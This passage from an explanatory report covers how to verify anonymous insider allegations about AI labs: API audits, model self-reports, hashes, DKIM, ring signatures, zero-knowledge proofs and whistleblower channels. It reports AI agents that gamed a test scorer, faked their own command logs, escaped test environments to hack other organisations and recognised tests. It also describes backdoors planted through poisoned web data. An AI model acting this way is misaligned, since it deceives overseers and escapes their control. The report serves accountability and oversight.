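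A dishonest service could try to recognise the test and send those requests to the real model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed their method to avoid patterns of queries that a service could detect. A service could also answer only a fraction of requests with a cheaper model, which is the problem that TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses. The auditor runs an authentic copy of the model and calculates how surprising it finds each answer from the service. An answer is surprising if the copy would have given its words a low probability. Each answer gets a score:

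*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest services use different settings, which shift all the scores together. So the auditor first adjusts the copy's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, until the scores centre on zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a limit based on many legitimate settings.

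With 200 requests, the method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It never detected the substitution in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

These tests need an authentic copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for a closed model such as Claude. But they can compare a closed model with itself on two dates. Some interfaces return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word and its alternatives. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that comparing these can detect a change as small as one step of extra training. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that log probabilities offer stronger guarantees than tests based on the text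 alone.

A detected change may be innocent. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) includes changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a company adds to every conversation) among the many kinds of change to a deployed model. But a researcher who records a baseline before the lab hears of the allegation will at least know if something changed afterwards.

### Asking the model about itself

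A claimant may send a screenshot in which a chatbot "admits" that its developer trained it to deceive people. This is weak evidence even if the screenshot is real, because a model has no record of its training to consult and its developer can train it to give almost any account of itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) similarly argues that a model's denial or affirmation of consciousness is not evidence if its developer trained it to give that answer.

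Training made the AuditBench models deny behaviours they had. But when the researchers altered some models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on those false leads.

Models are also poor at predicting what they will do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models and model variants how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then measured how often they did. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.24 when models saw the exact test questions, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" based on the same questions did as well, at 0.28. The models also predicted better behaviour from themselves than from a generic agent.

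Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of behaviour rather than accounts of training, and self-reports can sometimes be informative. Many of the AuditBench models readily confessed to their real behaviours before the researchers trained them not to. A confession is therefore a good reason to run a proper test, which is still worth running if the model denies the behaviour.

### How a test can mislead

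The lab may change the model after it learns of the allegation, so a test that worked before may stop working. Researchers should save the model's complete answers with their dates, settings and version names, and have a second team repeat the test before anyone asks the lab for comment. If the behaviour then disappears, that does not prove guilt, because an innocent lab would also fix a reported fault.

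An impostor can describe an oddity that anyone could have found. One AuditBench behaviour was withholding information when users might harm animals, and the investigator identified it in 60 of 64 runs using chat alone. Someone could discover such a habit in a public model, then pose as an engineer whose managers had ordered it. A test would confirm the habit and make the invented order seem more believable, even though the result is almost no evidence that the claimant is an insider.

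A trigger that nobody would find by accident is better evidence of inside knowledge. A random string of eight lower-case letters, for example, is one of about 209 billion possibilities. But the claimant might be an outsider who planted the trigger on public web pages. Labs train on text from the web, and an attacker can install a backdoor by corrupting a tiny fraction of a model's training data. The outsider could later "reveal" the trigger, and the model would behave as described even though the lab knew nothing about it.

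The lab may also have disclosed the behaviour already, as OpenAI had with the difficulty of monitoring Astra's reasoning. The recipient should search the model's published documentation before treating a confirmed behaviour as a secret.

A test that finds no misbehaviour can mislead if the model recognises it as a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during the UK AI Security Institute's test. Newer Anthropic models took fewer such actions in the study's own tests, but some of the models were well aware that they were being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether the newer models behaved better or had become better at recognising tests. Prompts that resemble ordinary requests reduce this risk, and an insider may know which details would reveal a test to the model.

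### Fixing a date with a hash

A claimant can prove that they wrote something by a certain date without revealing it at the time. They use a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters (64 for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and there is no publicly known practical way to make two different files that produce the same string.

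Suppose the claimant expects the lab to withdraw a model next month. They write the prediction in a file, add a long random password and calculate the file's hash. They publish only the hash, somewhere with a date others can trust, such as a newspaper's small ads. If the lab withdraws the model, the claimant releases the file, and anyone can check that its hash matches the published one.

The random password matters because a short prediction is easy to guess. Without it, someone at the lab could hash a few thousand likely sentences until one matched. MD5, the older hash function in the 4chan text about OpenAI, is unsuitable because people can make two different files with the same MD5 hash. A cheat could prepare one file for each outcome and reveal whichever turned out right.

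A matching hash proves only that the file existed by the date the hash was published. A forger can hash a forged memo as easily as a real one. Someone could also publish hashes of 20 different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true, so a recipient should ask how many other hashes were published. It is best to agree in advance on a single hash and a single place to publish it.

Researchers can also publish a hash of their test plan before the first trial. The lab then cannot plausibly accuse them of choosing the pass mark afterwards, and it does not see the prompts early enough to prepare for them.

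### What METR learned inside OpenAI

No customer could have tested an allegation about the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The evidence was in OpenAI's records, and METR saw part of them at OpenAI's invitation.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

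OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart during a hacking test. The records showed that about 1,200 of them had found a shared message board and about 700 went on to join the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

The investigators also checked for missing records. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A recipient with a large leak can run a similar check, because a file missing from one set of records may leave a trace in another.

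METR still could not check everything. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, so METR could not query it, and METR could request data but not search the company's systems itself. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes it.

In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had also faked part of the log of its own commands. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes the observed fakes as tests that were easy to notice. But the three people reviewing the transcripts had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

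The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Suppose a claimant alleged that OpenAI's managers knew about the message boards for weeks and did nothing. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had been making such boards since at least May, which would support part of the claim. But the inquiry did not cover which managers knew or what they did about it. METR also acknowledges that it was aware while drafting that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, although it stands by its conclusions.

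### What can the EU inspect?

The European Commission can investigate a developer without being invited. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If those are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model and request access through the programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of its yearly sales.

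For a model on sale in the EU, these powers give officials much of what an outside researcher lacks. They could run a claimant's test and also demand the internal test reports that would show what the company knew. Their powers over a model that a lab has never released are less clear, because the Act exempts research. The first answer may come from a case involving OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office had begun asking questions and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied.

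*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. In early December, the Commission said it had so far only requested information from the two companies and was assessing their replies.

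## Can someone prove they work at a lab without giving a name?

When outsiders cannot test an allegation, it matters whether the claimant really works at the lab. A claimant who fears dismissal may want to prove that and reveal nothing else. Nora Trapp, an engineer at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, has built tools for this. She points out that a journalist must learn enough about a source to trust the complaint, but a court may later force the journalist to reveal what they learned. Ideally, an impostor couldn't produce the proof, and the lab couldn't use it to help find the source.

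### Simple proofs

Some proofs need no special software.

| Proof | Who learns the claimant's name | Who else could pass |
|---|---|---|
| A reply from a work email address | The recipient, and the lab if it reads the message | Anyone who has broken into the account |
| A payslip shown to a lawyer | The lawyer | A forger, if the lawyer sees only a copy |
| A colleague who vouches | The colleague | An outsider with a friend at the lab |
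| A live view of an internal system | Perhaps nobody, but the lab may log the session | A hacker with a stolen login, or someone with a good mock-up |

A payslip is as easy to forge as a memo. The lawyer can get better evidence by watching the client sign in to the payroll website on the lawyer's own computer. On the client's computer, the page's text could be changed in seconds with the browser's built-in tools. A colleague's word is useful only if the recipient already knows the colleague works at the lab.

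If the claimant offers a live view of an internal system, the recipient should choose which page to open, so that the claimant can't rely on a prepared screenshot. The page should be one the claimant visits every day, since an unusual search would stand out in the lab's logs. A recipient who has never seen the real system may still need a former employee to say whether it looks right.

Anonymous staff boards have automated the email check. Fortune (2015) described Memo, where people confirmed their employer through an email generated by LinkedIn and then posted without a name. Memo had 10,000 users from up to 1,000 companies, and several employers had sent it cease-and-desist letters. Readers of these boards don't see names, but the operator may hold users' work addresses. In December 2018 TechCrunch reported that Blind, another staff board, had left a database server without a password,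 which exposed some users' email addresses.

### What a mail server's signature proves

Most organisations' mail servers automatically sign outgoing email using the DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) standard. The server hashes the body and some of the header lines, such as the sender and the date, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can look up the matching public key in the internet's domain records and check the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the signed text.

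Under the standard *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011), the owner of a domain that signs a message claims only "some responsibility" for it, and the signer need not be the author. A valid signature shows that the signed content has not changed since the server signed it.

A claimant might provide an email in which a safety manager writes that a model failed a test. A valid signature from the lab's domain is strong evidence that the lab's server sent those words, but it is no evidence that the model failed. It also doesn't show that the manager typed the message. Nor does it show that the claimant works at the lab, because a hacker who copied the mailbox would have the same file. The lab could also use its own server to sign a false email that it wanted to plant.

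The designers meant these signatures to stop spam in transit, but journalists now use them to authenticate leaks. In 2016 WikiLeaks displayed the result of the signature check beside each email that hackers had stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. *Ok Google* (Green, 2020) lists later uses by ProPublica and the Associated Press. The check often covers only part of a leak. Bloomberg News (2025) had thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein, strongly authenticated some of them, and found evidence that someone had deleted others.

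A recipient needs the original email file with its full headers, because a screenshot or pasted text has no signature to check. An email that never left the lab may have no signature either, since the standard requires a server to sign a message only before it leaves the organisation. Old signatures may also be weak. In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris showed that Google and other companies were using keys that a rented computer could crack in hours, and he forged emails from Google's founders to prove it. Companies replace their keys periodically, so it makes sense to save the public key when the email arrives.

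Providing a verifiable email can expose the claimant. The signature usually covers the "To" line, so the claimant can't remove that line without invalidating the signature. Leaving it in may be safe if the email went to 300 people but dangerous if it went to four. Other header lines can identify the exact mailbox the copy came from, but servers usually leave these unsigned, so the claimant can delete them.

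Green wants Google to publish its old secret signing keys, so that anyone could forge an old email and a thief could no longer prove that stolen mail was real. *KeyForge*, by Specter, Park and Green, presents a system that would make email impossible to attribute later. These changes would help blackmail victims but deprive whistleblowers of one of their few strong proofs. A recipient can protect against this by publishing a hash of the email on the day it arrives, which shows that the signed message existed before the key was published.

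### Signing as one of a group

A ring signature proves that someone on a list signed a message without revealing who. In *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), Rivest, Shamir and Tauman imagined a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary digital signature would identify the cabinet member, and an anonymous message could have come from anyone.

The scheme requires everyone on the list to have a public key, which others can see, and a matching secret key. Anyone can use a public key to scramble data, but only the owner of the matching secret key can unscramble it. Suppose the list contains three engineers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and Ben wants to sign.

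1. Ben hashes his message. The result becomes the key for an ordinary encryption method, *E*, whose reverse is *D*.
2. He picks a random string, *v*.
3. He picks random strings *x*₁ for Ana and *x*₃ for Chloe, and scrambles each with that person's public key to get *y*₁ and *y*₃.
4. He calculates the one value of *y*₂ that makes this equation true:

*E*(*y*₃ ⊕ *E*(*y*₂ ⊕ *E*(*y*₁ ⊕ *v*))) = *v*

5. He unscrambles *y*₂ with his own secret key to get *x*₂.
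6. He publishes the message, the three public keys, *v*, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃.

The symbol ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and combining with the same string again undoes it. Ben can therefore work forwards from the *v* inside the brackets and backwards from the *v* on the right until only *y*₂ is missing:

*y*₂ = *E*(*y*₁ ⊕ *v*) ⊕ *D*(*D*(*v*) ⊕ *y*₃)

To check the signature, the journalist scrambles each *x* with its owner's public key and sees whether the calculation ends at the *v* it started from. This loop is the "ring." An outsider could pick all three *x* values at random, but the loop would almost certainly not close, because closing it requires one of the three owners' secret keys.

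Ben calculated *x*₂ and picked the other two values at random, but nobody can tell afterwards which one he calculated. Rivest and his co-authors prove that every valid set of values is equally likely, no matter who signs. If the list has *r* people, the signature gives an investigator at most a 1 in *r* chance of naming the signer, even with unlimited computing power. A judge who ordered the journalist to hand over the signature would learn nothing more from it.

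Ana and Chloe don't have to agree to this or even know about it. That makes the scheme different from the older group signature, in which a manager sets up the group and can unmask a member. A lab is unlikely to set up a group for leakers, and if it did, it would probably appoint the manager.

The recipient has to check every key on the list. An impostor can add their own key under an invented name and sign with it, so if even one key out of 5,000 is unchecked, the signature doesn't prove that the signer works at the lab. The scheme also works only for people who have public keys, and many recruiters and lawyers at a lab don't have one. Programmers often do, because the code-sharing site GitHub publishes the public keys its users log in with, and developers have built a tool that lets someone sign as an unnamed member of a chosen set of GitHub users.

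A claimant who trusts a reporter with their name can instead sign for a list of just the two of them. The reporter knows the claimant wrote the message because no one else on the list could have, but can't prove this to others, since the reporter could have made the same signature. If the lab later obtains the file, the signature won't show which of them wrote it.

### Proofs from a login or an email

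A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that data they hold has a certain property without revealing the rest of the data. A whistleblower could use one to show that they hold an email or login record that carries a company's signature and belongs to somebody with an address at the lab.

A developer at the cryptocurrency company Aztec built StealthNote, a message board that uses "Sign in with Google". When a user signs in this way, Google returns a signed token containing the user's name, email address and company domain. Lisa A. (2025) explains in *StealthNote* that the user's browser adds a hash of the message to the login request, so Google's signature covers the hash too. The browser then produces a proof that the token is genuine and contains this domain and this hash. Readers see the message, the domain and the proof, while the name and email address stay on the user's device.

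The login is the weak point. Fischietto's *How It Works* describes a whistleblowing tool with a similar design, which sends the hash of the report to the login provider and later includes it in the public proof. The provider could therefore match a published report to the account that requested the login. Fischietto's makers nonetheless write that "no data leaves the browser". A company that uses Google's business accounts can also look up which outside services its staff have signed in to. Google's own employees should avoid both tools. Designers could prevent the provider from matching reports to accounts by keeping the value they send to it out of the public proof.

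With ZK Email, the user's computer checks the DKIM signature on an email, extracts the part to be disclosed, such as the sender's domain, and creates a proof that hides everything else. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for this on a recent MacBook Pro. One version took 4 to 15 seconds to make a proof and 2 to 6 seconds to check it. Another took 7 to 33 seconds to make a proof and 0.2 seconds to check it.

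The test has to show that the claimant *sent* the email, because anyone the lab has emailed, such as a rejected job applicant, also has a validly signed message from its domain. The Harvard team's prototype generates a random grocery list. The claimant emails the list from their work account to a personal address, downloads the message and uploads it to the tool. Only someone who could send from that account would have a signed copy of that list, and the email looks like an errand to the employer. The server that checks the email would normally see the sender's address, though a zero-knowledge proof could hide it.

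A cautious claimant might use Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, for the personal address. Londhe and colleagues note that Proton Mail alters messages in a way that makes the body impossible to verify, so the grocery list would have to go in the subject line.

Trapp's team also built a browser extension for people whose work email address LinkedIn or GitHub has confirmed. It proves what the website sent to the user's browser while blacking out the name. Another prototype checks whether the claimant is on the company's network, disguising the connection as a visit to an ordinary website. It issues a signed token as evidence that an anonymous user was recently inside that network. But guests can also use office networks, and smaller companies have no recognisable block of IP addresses.

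#### Who uses these tools, and has anyone audited them?

StealthNote's early users came from cryptocurrency firms and universities and posted greetings and messages supporting privacy tools, according to BitDegree's *StealthNote Uses Zero-Knowledge Proof to Let Employees Go Incognito*. Trapp's team built its prototypes for Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in technology companies and government. GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* reports that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 submissions to a test version of its encrypted store, and that the vast majority of new clients wanted to stay anonymous. This is good evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how many people used the new tools to verify their jobs. Neither Lisa A. nor Trapp mentions an outside audit.

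The best-examined system of this kind is zkLogin, which cryptocurrency wallets use to let people approve payments with a Google or Facebook login. Its designers report more than 7.6 million transactions. In 2023, three consultants from zkSecurity spent six person-weeks reviewing its proof code and some related software, and found no important security problems. In *Analysis and Vulnerabilities in zkLogin*, Celi, Haddadi and Den Hartog (2026) found serious problems in the system around that code.

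The problems were outside the mathematics. The proof program searched the login token for certain words without checking that the token was properly formed, so it accepted tokens that gave two different values for the same field. The system also turned a login record meant to last minutes into a long-lived permission. Celi explains in *zkLogin* that many wallets sent the whole token to an outside company to have the proof made, although the point of a zero-knowledge proof is to keep the token private. A whistleblower who used such a wallet would reveal their name to that company. A recipient who hears that a tool has passed an audit should ask which parts the auditors examined.

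Recipients should also run the checking software themselves, because a claimant can easily send a link to a fake page that shows a green tick.

#### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential is a reusable version of the same idea. An issuer checks someone once and signs a statement such as "employee of this lab". The holder can later prove they have such a statement, and neither the issuer nor the recipients can link one use to another. Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1980s. In *Wispy*, Shroyer designs a related system for groups such as a university department, where junior staff could speak anonymously and the group could still enforce its rules.

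No one issues AI lab employees a credential that proves where they work without naming them. A company has little reason to give its staff one to use with reporters. A union or professional association could, if enough employees signed up before any of them had something to report.

### How each extra fact narrows the field

The anonymity set is everyone who could be the source, given what the claimant has revealed. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, of whom 300 work on one model and 12 attended a meeting about it. The claimant starts with the 2% chance of being genuine from the newsroom example, then proves that they work at the lab, that they work on the model, and that they attended the meeting. All the numbers are invented, and each likelihood ratio applies to someone who has already passed the checks above it.

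| What the claimant has proved | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claimant is genuine | People who could be the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 2% | Anyone |
| Works at the lab | 50 | 51% | 5,000 |
| Works on the model | 5 | 84% | 300 |
| Attended the meeting | 4 | 95% | 12 |

The last proof raises the recipient's confidence by 11 percentage points but narrows the pool of possible sources from 300 people to 12. If the recipient needs to be 80% sure before publishing, the second proof was enough. The meeting is worth asking about only if the allegation depends on what somebody said there.

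Small remarks can do the same damage. Suppose a sixth of the staff work in London and two-fifths joined in the past two years. If neither fact has anything to do with who attended the meeting, the expected number of attendees who fit both is

12 × 1/6 × 2/5 = 0.8.

A claimant who has proved attendance, complains about the Tube and mentions still being fairly new has probably identified themselves.

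Even the full 12 gives less protection than it seems to, because the 1 in 12 chance assumes that the lab has no other information. If two attendees had already objected in writing, managers would start with them, whether or not either was the source. Using the tool can also shrink the group. Even a perfect proof that hides its author among 5,000 people wouldn't protect that author if the lab can see its staff's logins and only one employee signed in to StealthNote in the week the message appeared.

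### Stolen accounts, former staff and watchful employers

A thief who controls a work account can pass nearly all of these checks. A reply from the work address, a grocery list and a Google login may all depend on one password, so they count as one piece of evidence. Asking for a fresh proof some weeks later would catch a hacker who had since lost access, but not someone renting the account from a willing employee. Anonymity makes renting safer because nobody can trace the proof back to the employee.

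Trapp answers that outsiders rarely pose as insiders at large technology companies, citing Psst's fieldwork, and that lawyers and journalists would filter out false reports later. Impostors may have been rare among the people who contacted Psst early on, but they have more reason to try once a channel becomes known and trusted. Relying on lawyers and journalists to filter reports still leaves the recipient to detect impostors.

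Anonymous proofs also make it hard to count people, since one employee could pose as 20. Designers can make every proof from the same account carry the same code, so the recipient can tell that 20 posts came from one person. Londhe and colleagues warn that the email provider may be able to work out the code and connect it to a name, so reliable counting partly conflicts with complete anonymity.

In 2024 a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and MIT proposed personhood credentials, which trusted issuers such as governments would give out, at most one per person. Holders could prove to a website that they are real people, using a different pseudonym on each site, and neither the issuer nor the sites could link the pseudonyms. A reporting channel that required a credential could stop one operator from submitting many AI-written tips under different names. It would not stop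 a real person from lying about where they work, and people can lend or sell their credentials.

Former employees often have more freedom to speak, but they have lost their work accounts. Harvard's LinkedIn method still works for them if they confirmed their work address before leaving. An old signed email from their work account to a personal one might also work, provided someone has kept the public key from that time. Either would prove past employment, which is enough when the allegation is about past events. Contractors are harder to classify because some have lab addresses and would pass as employees, while others use their agency's domain and would fail even after years of work at the lab.

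An employer can watch for employees trying to prove where they work. Companies often install software on work laptops that lets them read encrypted traffic, which would reveal the disguised connection that Harvard's network check uses. Google and Amazon have blocked this disguise on their own services since 2018. According to GIJN, Psst repeatedly tells people never to use a work device. Using a personal phone on the office Wi-Fi would follow that advice and pass the network check, unless the Wi-Fi requires a staff login.

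Few insiders will have any of this ready when they need it, and a frightened person is unlikely to learn about ring signatures that evening. The Harvard team therefore built on things many employees already have, such as a work address and a LinkedIn profile. It would also help if hundreds of people at a lab signed in to a staff board for everyday complaints, because one more login would then attract no attention. Even the greetings on StealthNote may be useful for this reason.

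These tools can show that a claimant had access to what they describe only if everyone on the list of possible signers had that access. Recipients seldom have such a list for a team inside a lab, but the author list of a model's technical report comes close. The person who accused Huawei of copying a competitor's model claimed to be a named author of some of the company's technical reports. If everyone named on one of those reports had a public key, that person could have proved the claim without revealing which name was theirs. Readers would then have known that a contributor wrote the letter, but not whether the accusation was true.

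## How do reporting channels handle unknown insiders?

Most employees who decide to report something about an AI lab will start with a web form, a tip line or a lawyer, and how that channel works largely determines what the recipient can find out about them. If a form has no reply address, the recipient has only one message to judge, whereas a two-way inbox lets the recipient ask questions and compare the answers with what the person wrote earlier.

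The table compares seven channels, two of which belong to the European Commission. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, takes tips and pays for some. SB 53 is a 2025 California law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Newsrooms use SecureDrop, which is free software, to receive documents from anonymous sources. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, offers a consultation service called Third Opinion. Psst, the nonprofit for which Harvard engineers built their proofs of employment, wants to hold each report in a locked store until another report matches it.

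| Channel | Who may report | Anonymous? | Follow-up questions | What deters false reports | Who judges the technical content | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a provider | Yes | Anonymous two-way inbox | Penalties for knowing falsehoods, if anyone can find the sender | The Commission's AI Office | EU law against retaliation, since August 2026 |
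| EU complaint tool | Any person or organisation | No | Ordinary contact details | The complainant's name is on file | The AI Office | Confidential handling |
| SEC | Anyone | Yes, but a reward requires a lawyer | Direct or through the lawyer | Declaration under penalty of perjury | Securities staff | Federal law against retaliation, for securities matters |
| SB 53 | Lab staff responsible for critical safety risks | Yes, inside large labs | The lab must send monthly updates | Protection requires reasonable cause | The lab, or the state attorney general | State law against retaliation |
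| SecureDrop | Anyone | Yes | Through a secret codename | Nothing built in | Reporters and experts they consult | Technical anonymity and the reporter's promise |
| Third Opinion | AI insiders with a question | Yes | Anonymous platform | Little to gain, since nobody is accused | Experts whom the insider helps choose | Anonymity; the insider shares no secrets |
| Psst's escrow (prototype) | People who pass an employment check | Yes | After release | The check and the need for a match | Lawyers and journalists, after release | Encryption until release |

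### The two EU forms

The European Commission opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) says that employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it. The AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Commission describes an inbox where people can attach documents, follow their report's progress and answer questions without giving a name.

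Officials will find the eligibility rule hard to enforce on an anonymous sender, who only has to claim to qualify. The inbox is more useful because officials can use it to test what the sender knows.

Confidentiality was the main safeguard until August 2026, when the EU Whistleblower Directive began to cover reports about the AI Act. The Directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, and it requires EU countries to penalise those who knowingly report falsehoods. These penalties may deter an employee with a grudge, but they are unlikely to deter a hoaxer on another continent. The Directive also probably protects an engineer in San Francisco much less than a colleague in Paris, because it works through the national laws of EU countries.

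Someone with no professional link to a lab can use the complaint tool, but must give a name and contact details. The European Commission also tells people not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the Act. Those articles set out the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, such as testing the most powerful ones for serious risks. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for such complaints. A university researcher who discovers a hidden trigger in a chatbot may therefore have no suitable form. The researcher can still write to the AI Office, but not through the anonymous inbox.

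### Sworn tips to the SEC

The SEC acts on breaches of securities law, so a claimant has to turn an allegation about a model into one about what a company told investors or how it silenced its staff. OpenAI whistleblowers made the second kind of complaint in 2024, alleging that the company's agreements discouraged employees from contacting regulators.

Anyone can send the SEC an anonymous tip, but an anonymous person who wants a reward must have a lawyer. The lawyer checks the client's identity document, such as a passport or driving licence, keeps a copy of the form the client signed under penalty of perjury, and submits the tip. The client can stay anonymous to the SEC at this stage but must reveal their name before it pays the reward.

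When someone reports to an agency anonymously through a lawyer, the agency does not initially record their name. The lawyer keeps a signed declaration on file, which gives the client a reason not to lie. But the lawyer certifies only the client's identity, not where they work or what they could have seen there, so a short seller posing as an employee would pass with a valid passport.

### Who does SB 53 leave out?

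SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer those employees an anonymous internal channel. A lab can confirm that someone works there far more easily than any outsider can, but it is also the accused party.

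California's AI law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks, so an engineer on the billing team who happens to find a hidden trigger would not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. The danger must also meet a threshold, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) adds that the law lists the ways the harm must come about, and Ganz and Koch would leave that open.

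A model that refuses to help forge prescriptions in tests but helps customers do it would probably fall below the threshold. But an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The billing engineer who reports such a statement may therefore be protected. Protection is weakest for reports of dangers that are legal and smaller than a catastrophe.

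### SecureDrop and Third Opinion

A source using SecureDrop opens a newsroom's submission page in the Tor Browser, which hides the source's internet address. The page generates a random codename of several words. The source uploads a message or files, and later enters the codename to read the reporter's reply. Reporters open the files on a computer that never connects to the internet, which also protects them against someone posing as an insider to plant malware.

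A codename lets a reporter compare answers over several weeks with some confidence that they come from the same source. It isn't evidence that the source works at a lab, and one person can create 20 codenames in an afternoon.

Third Opinion is for insiders who are unsure whether anything is wrong. Ganz and Koch describe it as a way to ask independent experts, chosen jointly with the insider, questions that don't reveal confidential information. For example, a lab employee might ask how large a gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use would worry an expert, without sending the results of a secret test.

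An impostor gains little from asking, so AIWI has less need to verify identities. But recipients should know that an impostor could use the service to learn what experts find convincing before approaching a reporter, and that a claimant might present an expert's reply as support. An expert who says a gap of 30 percentage points would be serious has not confirmed that the gap exists.

### How information escrow works

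The first person to report takes the greatest risk, and many people would come forward only if they knew that someone else had too. An information escrow is a trusted store that releases a report only when a condition is met, usually the arrival of a matching one. Callisto, an American nonprofit, has used the idea to connect students who name the same person as their attacker. Trapp describes how the prototype for Psst would do it for employees:

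1. An employee writes a report, proves where they work and labels the report, for instance "Company Y, fraud".
2. The employee's device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst's lawyers, can read it.
3. The device splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to several servers, each under a different organisation's control.
4. The servers hold the fragments, which are unreadable on their own.
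5. A second person files a report with the same label. If the recipient has set the threshold at two, the servers now send their fragments to the recipient.
6. The recipient combines enough fragments to rebuild both reports, and decrypts them.

The splitting draws on a method known as secret sharing. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three servers should be enough to recover it. The device picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

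*y* = 7 + 3*x*.

The servers receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at the secret, 7. A server that has only (1, 10) can't work out the secret, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. If one server fails, the other two can still recover the report. Real systems use the same idea with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible secret equally likely to someone with too few points.

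An impostor could still file the second report. A lab that suspects a leak could ask a loyal employee to submit something under a likely label, and that employee would pass the employment check because they do work there. The lab would not see the first report, which only the recipient can decrypt. But the recipient would read it before there was a real second witness, and might believe that two people agreed. If the recipient then told both reporters about the match, the lab would learn that it had a leaker.

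Cheap impersonation makes accidental matches more likely too. Suppose that, after a genuine first report, real matching reports arrive at an average rate of 0.2 a year and false ones at 0.1 a year. These figures are invented. The chance that the first match is false is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 33%.

If false reports become ten times as common, it rises to 1 / (1 + 0.2), or about 83%.

Requiring three reports would stop a lone impostor but not one with several stolen accounts, and it would make real insiders wait longer. At 0.2 real matches a year, an honest first reporter already has an 82% chance of finding no real match within a year. A year is too long to wait if the allegation concerns a model the lab will release next month.

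Recipients can treat a match between two reports as a reason to read them, not as corroboration. Two people who saw the same test should agree, without prompting, on details such as its date or the team that ran it. An outsider who produced the match by guessing the label won't know these details. Someone planted by the lab might, so the recipient should keep each reporter unaware of the other until it has checked both.

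### What thirty whistleblowers did

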